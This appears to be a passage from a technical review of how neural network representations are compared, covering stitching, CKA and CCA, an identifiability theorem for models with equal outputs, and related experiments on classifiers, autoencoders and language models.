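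Some of these experiments do not follow the usual procedure of training the stitch on the receiver's own task, but another, by Smith and colleagues, does. They made a set of digit pictures in which each digit has its own background colour, so either shape or colour is enough to classify a picture. They then stitched a model that relies only on colour into one that relies only on shape. On these pictures, the stitched model was more accurate than the receiver alone.

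Both models classify this set with more than 98% accuracy, but they would disagree completely on a red 7 if red normally went with 0. The theorem requires equal outputs on every input, and if the test inputs all have matching colour and shape, the outputs may look nearly equal even though this premise is false. This problem affects CCA and regression as well as stitching, because all three depend on the choice of inputs.

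### Inputs that look the same to the sender

Athanasiadis and colleagues developed a form of stitching meant to detect such differences. For each training image x, they adjust random noise until the sender's representation of it is almost the same as its representation of x. They then fit the stitch on these artificial inputs, using the receiver's outputs or activations for the same inputs as targets, and test it on ordinary images.

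If the receiver also treats the artificial input like the original image, the targets are right and the stitch should work as usual. If the receiver treats it as noise, the targets have little to do with the image, and the stitch learns the wrong map.

Athanasiadis and colleagues tried this with ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. They trained one sender on images with a coloured pixel that indicated the class, and it did little better than chance on images without the pixel. They measured similarity by how well the stitched model's class probabilities agreed with the receiver's. Ordinary stitching, fitted and tested on images with the pixel, gave this sender a high similarity in the deep layers. Direct matching did too, so it does not solve the problem of a narrow set of inputs. In the new test, the similarity quickly fell to chance.

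With the new test, agreement also fell more steeply as the sender's training became less like the receiver's. It was highest when the sender was the receiver itself, lower when the sender was trained from a different seed, and lowest when the sender had learned its features without labels. Agreement was higher between networks trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs with small changes designed to cause errors) than between ordinary networks.

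The test checks a consequence of linear equivalence. If f(x) = A f′(x) for every input, then two inputs with the same embedding in the sender must also have the same embedding in the receiver. But the theorem predicts this only if the two models also have equal outputs on the artificial inputs. There is no particular reason to expect equal outputs on adjusted noise from two networks trained on photographs, so a failure most likely means that this condition does not hold there. Athanasiadis and colleagues do not claim to test the theorem, and they acknowledge that there is no independent standard for functional similarity.

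### Stitching in one direction

A stitch from one model to another may work even if the reverse stitch fails. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, attribute this to information loss. A layer computes its output from its input, but the input often cannot be recovered from the output.

To see how common this is, they fitted stitches in both directions between 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers with 14 architectures. The difference in relative accuracy between the two directions was most often close to zero, but for many pairs it was large. They therefore recommend fitting both stitches and reporting the lower score.

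When the linear match is exact, stitching in one direction is enough. If T f′(x) = f(x) for every input x and the receiver's embeddings span all m dimensions, T is invertible, and its inverse is the reverse stitch. When the match is only approximate, it is useful to test both directions. Suppose the sender's embedding has ten independent coordinates with equal variance, and the receiver's embedding has five of those coordinates plus a slightly noisy copy of each. Regression predicts the receiver's embedding almost perfectly from the sender's, but in the other direction it explains only about half the variance.

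Almudévar and Ortega also compared stitching accuracy with R². When R² was close to 1, the stitched network almost always reached at least 95% of the receiver's accuracy, but many pairs with a low R² did too. Their proof of the first result assumes that one representation determines the other exactly. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the error after stitching in terms of kernel alignment, a measure closely related to CKA. A perfect stitch is still possible when alignment is low, because CKA can be low for linearly equivalent representations.

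Stitching also gets harder as the task gets finer. Almudévar and Ortega evaluated the same representations on CIFAR-100's 100 original classes and on 20 broader groups of them. The relative accuracy was almost always higher for the broader groups. This fits the role that the number of outputs plays in the theorem.

### What stitching would show for language models

These experiments all used classifiers or autoencoders with few outputs compared with the tens of thousands of tokens in a language model's vocabulary. A final-layer stitch between two runs of a model such as Pythia-160M would be a stricter test, because most linear probes on its embeddings are not stitches.

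One could compare the calculated A and the fitted regression with a third map, T, fitted to the receiver's next-token probabilities. If the models came close to satisfying the theorem, all three maps would be nearly equal in every direction that the unembeddings constrain well. If only T worked, the receiver could use the sender's embeddings for prediction even though the two models' embeddings were not linearly equivalent.

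If a linear stitch between the middle layers of two language models succeeded, it would show that a linear map can turn the first model's representation into something the second model's later layers can use. Even an exact match would not confirm the theorem, which covers only the final layer.

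## Agreement and disagreement where the theorem does not apply

Most published comparisons of neural networks involve pairs that the theorem does not cover, because the networks have too few classes, the comparison concerns a hidden layer, or the two models differ in width or task. Researchers often find close agreement anyway. Interpreting that agreement requires knowing which of the theorem's premises fails and what else could make the representations similar.

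### Classifiers with fewer classes than dimensions

Many of the layer-matching and stitching experiments described above used classifiers that cannot meet the diversity condition. In a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, at least 503 of the 512 dimensions have no effect on the probabilities, and in an ImageNet ResNet-50, at least 1,049 of the 2,048.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, worked out what equal outputs imply when the diversity condition fails. Let V be the space that a model's differences of unembeddings span, and let P be the projection onto V. Since g(y) − g(y₀) lies in V,

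f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)] = P f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)],

so the probabilities depend only on P f(x). If two models have equal outputs and their embeddings span all dimensions, an invertible linear map connects P f(x) to the same projection in the other model. (If the embeddings do not span all dimensions either, a smaller subspace takes the place of V.) Marconato and colleagues call the dimension of this subspace the model's effective complexity. It is always the same for two models with equal outputs.

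A CIFAR-10 classifier has an effective complexity of at most nine, and P f(x) is a linear recoding of its ten centred logits. The canonical correlations between two such models' projected embeddings are therefore the same as those between their centred logits, which one can calculate from the models' outputs alone. Only comparing the other 503 embedding dimensions could show anything that the logits do not, and the theorem implies nothing about those dimensions.

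Two classifiers can still agree closely if each has collapsed its features, so that every image's embedding lies near the mean for its class. An affine map can send any ten points in general position to any other ten, so the nine directions that separate the class means match between the models, however each model arranges the classes. This agreement requires only that both models sort the images correctly. They may assign quite different probabilities, and the variation among images of the same class, which lies in the remaining directions, may be unrelated.

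The table gives the scores for such a pair with a width of 512 and plenty of images. These scores hold if the ten classes are equally common, their means are equally far apart, and the variation within classes is spread evenly over the other 503 directions.

| Share of variance between class means | CKA | SVCCA, keeping 99% of the variance | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
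| 90% | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 99.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

SVCCA jumps to 1 once the class means account for 99% of the variance, because the cut-off then removes all 503 unrelated directions. Mean CCA is 9/512, or about 0.02, in every row. For ImageNet and a width of 2,048, the same kind of agreement would give a mean CCA of 999/2,048, or 0.49, so the pair would look far more alike only because ImageNet has more classes.

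A high CKA or SVCCA between two classifiers may therefore reflect little more than that both have learned the labels, and a low mean CCA is not evidence against the theorem. Subtracting each class's mean from the embeddings before computing the score would be more informative, because the score would then measure how similarly the models represent differences among images of the same class.

### Earlier layers

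For hidden layers, the relevant result is the bound by Nelson and colleagues, which requires equal outputs and later layers that roughly preserve distances. Its proof is short. Let f(x) now stand for the representation at a hidden layer and h for the rest of the network, so that the output is h(f(x)). If two networks have the same outputs, then h(f(x)) = h′(f′(x)). If h′ also never sends two different representations to the same output, one can invert it and write

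f′(x) = T(f(x)), where T applies h and then the inverse of h′.

Suppose that h and h′ stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. T then changes them by a factor of at most (1 + L)², or 1 + 2L + L². Nelson and colleagues assume that the representations fill a convex region, which lets them extend this limit from neighbouring points to all pairs. If Δ is the largest distance between two representations, T changes no distance by more than (2L + L²)Δ. By a 2001 theorem of Alestalo, Trotsenko and Väisälä, such a map lies everywhere within

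c √(2L + L²) Δ

of a rigid map, where c depends only on the dimension of the representation.

This bound is too loose to explain why the hidden layers of ordinary networks match. In three dimensions, c is about 18.8, so the permitted error exceeds Δ, the full extent of the representation, unless L is below 0.0014. The later layers would have to preserve distances to within 0.14%, and the requirement gets stricter as the dimension grows.

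Few networks can come close to this. A classifier that collapses its classes shrinks the distances between images of the same class almost to zero, so its L is very large. In a transformer, successive layers have the same width, and a map between spaces of equal dimension that preserves all distances is rigid, so if L were close to zero, the later layers would do little except rotate the representation. The decoder of an autoencoder has more freedom because it can turn two numbers into hundreds of pixel values, and a map into a larger space can bend the smaller one without stretching it, as when one rolls up a sheet of paper.

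The extension to language models and classifiers also has a gap. Nelson and colleagues treat the final embedding of these models as the output of h. The proof requires the outputs of h to be exactly equal, but equal probabilities fix the final embedding only up to an invertible linear map. If the layer being compared is the final embedding itself, then h is the identity, L is zero, and the bound implies that the final embeddings of two models with equal probabilities differ only by a rigid map. The stretched version of the cat, dog and bird classifier is a counterexample. Using the centred logits as the output would repair the argument, but the unembeddings would then have to preserve distances too.

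#### The autoencoder experiment

The theorem suits autoencoders better. A network that minimises squared error has a single best output for each input, the conditional mean, so perfectly trained networks would have identical outputs.

Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders from different starting weights on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each autoencoder compressed a 784-pixel picture into two numbers and then reconstructed it. The linear layers were orthogonal, so any distortion of distances in the decoder came mainly from the activation function, which multiplied negative values by a constant α. The network was linear at α = 1, and the activation function set negative values to zero at α = 0. The decoder's distortion factor 1 + L was at most 1/α³, which is 1.37 for α = 0.9 and 8 for α = 0.5.

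They tried six values of α with ten seeds each and discarded 11 of the 60 runs because of poor reconstruction. For the rest, they found the best rigid map between the two sets of compressed representations and measured the average error. The error approached zero as the estimated L did. The same happened when they trained separate autoencoders for each digit. Good reconstruction was not necessary for agreement, since the networks that reconstructed the digits worst were among those that agreed best.

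The trend is in the predicted direction, but the bound explains little of it. In two dimensions, c is at least 2.5, so even at α = 0.9 the architecture guarantees only an upper limit on the error that is more than twice the extent of the representation.

A simpler explanation is also possible, because changing α changes how nonlinear the network is as well as how much it distorts distances. At α = 1, the best the autoencoder can do is project each picture onto the two directions that capture most of the variation, as in principal component analysis. Every successful run would find the same plane, and runs could differ only in how they rotate or reflect the points on it. Networks with α slightly below 1 are nearly linear and may agree for a similar reason. Separating the two explanations would require decoders that are strongly nonlinear but still preserve distances.

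### Models of different widths and objectives

The result of Marconato and colleagues also applies to models of different widths, but only if their outputs are equal, which rules out the four sizes of GPT-2. They used it to find out which linear patterns two models with equal outputs must share. A familiar example of a linear pattern is that the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". They prove that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with a given output distribution or in none. In one of their illustrations, two models have equal outputs, but four embeddings that form a parallelogram in the first do not form one in the second, because the parallelogram lies partly in dimensions that do not affect the outputs. In both models, though, a linear boundary separates the texts for which "yes" is the most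 likely answer to "Is the text written in English?" from those for which "no" is, because this boundary depends on the outputs.

Two models with different training objectives may have no common set of outputs to compare. For example, a network that fills in hidden parts of images and one that names objects assign probabilities to different things. In such cases the theorem does not predict whether their representations will be similar, so any similarity or difference researchers find reflects the training or the data.

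Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, studied whether similarities between vision models depend on the choice of images. They computed linear CKA between every pair of 64 models on each of 23 datasets. For each pair of datasets, they then correlated the CKA scores from one with those from the other. A high correlation means that models that are relatively similar on one dataset tend to be relatively similar on the other.

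The training objective made the most difference to how well relative similarities carried over. They carried over best among self-supervised models, which learn without labels, and less well among classifiers and among models trained on images with text. Architecture and model size did not appear to matter much. The trends were the same with two other measures of similarity, one of which emphasises small distances. But the study used 64 existing models, and Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge that objective, data, architecture and size are often correlated across them. Training the same architecture on the same images with several objectives would give firmer evidence of the objective's effect.

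Training labels may constrain only part of a classifier's embedding space, which would explain the result for classifiers. On images that resemble the training classes, the constrained directions may largely determine the score. On satellite pictures or textures, more of the variance may lie in directions that training did not constrain, where two classifiers could differ widely. Ciernik and colleagues did not test this explanation.

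CKA's sensitivity to stretching could also produce some of the variation. For example, two representations of width 2 might differ by the map diag(10, 1). Their CKA is 0.71 on a dataset where both coordinates of the first representation have variance 1, but 1.00 on a dataset where its second coordinate has variance 0.01 instead. The linear relation is exact and mean CCA is 1 on both datasets. A more direct test would fit a linear map on one dataset and measure its error on another, because the theorem's matrix A has to work for every input.

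Ciernik and colleagues also found that models with more similar representations had more similar accuracy on datasets from a single domain, but this relation varied greatly for datasets that mix domains and was weak for specialised datasets, such as medical images. So the choice of images affects both the similarity score and what one can infer from it.

### Agreement inherited from the inputs

Two networks can also agree because they receive the same inputs. Pictures with similar pixels tend to have similar representations in the first few layers of almost any network, even one that has learned nothing. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed this with 20 images from CIFAR-10 in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two random networks by adding different sets of large random numbers to the weights of a trained ResNet-18. The CKA between the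 first layers of the random networks was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the first layers of the trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

Their correction adjusts the matrices that CKA compares, which contain each network's similarities between inputs. They compute a third matrix K₀ from the raw pixels, find the multiple of K₀ that best fits each network's matrix, and subtract it from that matrix. As one would expect, CKA between the remainders was higher for the trained pair (0.72) than for the random pair (0.43).

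They also tested the correction on a larger scale by comparing an ImageNet ResNet-18 with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They counted how many of these pairs scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks, which they made by either adding noise to the trained weights or shuffling the weights within each layer. The networks have eight blocks of layers, numbered from the input.

| Block | CKA, noise | CKA, shuffled | Corrected CKA, noise | Corrected CKA, shuffled |
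|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 7 and 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The correction helps most in blocks 3 and 4 and hardly at all after that. Its failure in the last blocks may reflect real differences, because the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 networks have different classes, so there is little reason for their late layers to match. But the failure also means that the experiment provides no evidence about final embeddings. The random networks are altered copies of a trained one, so they may not behave exactly like untrained networks.

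Cui and colleagues trained five ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. Even after correcting for similarity between the input images, they found that each layer of one network was most similar to the corresponding layer of another. Input similarity therefore does not fully explain the agreement between corresponding layers, which may also come from the shared architecture or from what the networks learned, for example.

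Measures that suit the theorem are at least as vulnerable to this problem. Suppose the first layer multiplies the pixels by an invertible matrix. Before the nonlinearity, its output is linearly equivalent to the pixels, and therefore to the output of the same layer in any other such network, trained or not, so mean CCA between the two outputs is exactly 1. The correction by Cui and colleagues does not transfer here, because the corrected CKA, like the original, is invariant only to rotations and uniform rescaling. One could instead predict each representation from the pixels by regression and compute CCA between the residuals. At later layers, the score between two untrained networks on the same inputs would be a useful baseline.

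#### Comparisons between image and language models

Shuffling one model's inputs, the control described earlier, removes a different kind of false agreement. Gröger and colleagues used it to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. Part of the evidence was that more capable language models have representations more similar to those of image models.

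Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison for 204 pairs of models, using 1,024 pictures and their captions. For each pair of models, they took the highest score over all combinations of layers, and they did the same for every shuffle. This correction matters because more capable models tend to be wider and deeper. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same correction for all its measures.

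| Measure | Correlation with language-model capability, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of ten nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Much of the apparent trend in CKA and Procrustes distance therefore came from width and depth, though a weaker correlation remains. The overlap of nearest neighbours hardly changed. Its chance level for k neighbours and n inputs is k/(n − 1), which is 0.01 here and does not depend on width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart inputs are. They found a similar pattern for video models.

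The theorem does not predict this agreement, because an image model and a language model share neither inputs nor outputs. Even when two models have equal outputs, the theorem does not predict that their embeddings have the same neighbours, since a linear map can stretch the embeddings and change which ones are close together. Whatever produces the agreement must therefore constrain neighbours more than linear equivalence does.

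Some of the agreement may come from overlap in the data, which shuffling cannot rule out. Football pictures tend to be green, and their captions tend to contain the word "football", so comparing pictures by colour and captions by words could find some of the same neighbours without any deeper understanding. Shuffling breaks this link along with every other link between a picture and its caption, so the overlap counts as real agreement. The random networks in Cui and colleagues' demonstration could pass a shuffling test for the same reason. Running the comparison with colour histograms and word counts in place of the models could show roughly how much the overlap contributes. However, a fixed overlap in the data cannot by itself explain why agreement increases with capability.

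### Why the maps are often close to rotations

The theorem allows any invertible matrix between two models' embeddings, but researchers often find that a rotation does nearly as well. For two runs of Pythia-160M, a rotation with one scale factor fitted almost as closely as an unrestricted linear map. Rotations also worked equally well for stitching the later layers of CIFAR-10 networks.

These fits can exaggerate how close the map is to a rotation. Suppose an embedding has one direction with variance 900 and 99 directions with variance 1, and a second embedding is identical except that its values along the 99 small directions are doubled. The best rotation with a scale factor still explains 93% of the second embedding's variance, because the large direction dominates the error. The singular values of the fitted matrix are more informative. They are all equal if the map is a rotation with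 a scale factor, but in this example 99 of them are twice as large as the other.

If the singular values turn out to be nearly equal, training is the most likely cause. Starting weights usually come from a distribution that treats all directions of the embedding space alike. If one rotates the final layer's starting weights and the unembeddings together, plain gradient descent produces the same model in rotated form, but this does not hold for stretching. Separate runs should therefore end up with arbitrary rotations relative to each other, but they can share a preferred scale for each direction. The Adam optimiser, which most language models use, adjusts each coordinate separately and so breaks this rotational symmetry. This might explain the slight alignment of individual coordinates between separately trained Pythia models.

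#### What a penalty on size would do

A preference for small vectors is enough to determine the scale of every direction. Let F be the matrix whose columns are a model's embeddings and G the matrix whose columns are its centred unembeddings. Multiplying F by A and G by the inverse transpose of A leaves the logits unchanged, but it changes the total squared length of the vectors to

‖AF‖² + ‖(A⁻¹)ᵀG‖².

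This sum depends on A only through AᵀA. If the diversity condition holds, the sum has exactly one minimum as a function of AᵀA, because its first term is linear and its second is strictly convex. Two matrices with the same AᵀA differ only by a rotation or reflection. So if two models have equal outputs and each has the smallest vectors that can produce them, their embeddings agree up to a rotation or reflection.

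In the cat, dog and bird example, the squared lengths of the three embeddings and three unembeddings add up to 24 in the original model and 613 in the stretched one. Both models have the same cross-entropy loss, but adding even a weak penalty on size would give the original a lower total loss.

Real training often includes something similar, weight decay, which is a common form of regularisation that penalises the squared size of the weights. It acts directly on the unembeddings but only indirectly on the embeddings, through the weights of the layers that compute them. Many language models also normalise the representation just before the last layer, which largely separates its length from the size of the earlier weights. The argument therefore makes near-rotations plausible but does not guarantee them.

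Gradient descent has a related tendency even without a penalty. If the embedding is the output of a linear layer with weight matrix W, with no normalisation or nonlinearity between that layer and the inner product, then GGᵀ − WWᵀ stays constant throughout training when the learning steps are very small. The unembeddings then cannot grow in one direction unless W also grows in that direction, which rules out the extreme stretches that the theorem permits. Few modern networks have exactly this form, and Adam does not conserve GGᵀ − WWᵀ, so this too is only a partial explanation.

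Nelson and colleagues point to practices that make layers preserve distances, including weight decay, normalisation, residual connections and special starting weights. These practices could favour near-rotations at hidden layers, but the researchers' bound is much too loose to show that they do. In image classifiers, the reason may be simpler, because a rotation or reflection can align equally spaced class means in any order, up to scale.

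One could test the role of training by comparing pairs of language models trained with and without weight decay, and with Adam and plain gradient descent. For each pair, one would measure the spread of the singular values of A and the logit distance between the models. If weight decay is responsible, removing it should increase the spread, even for pairs whose outputs remain equally close.
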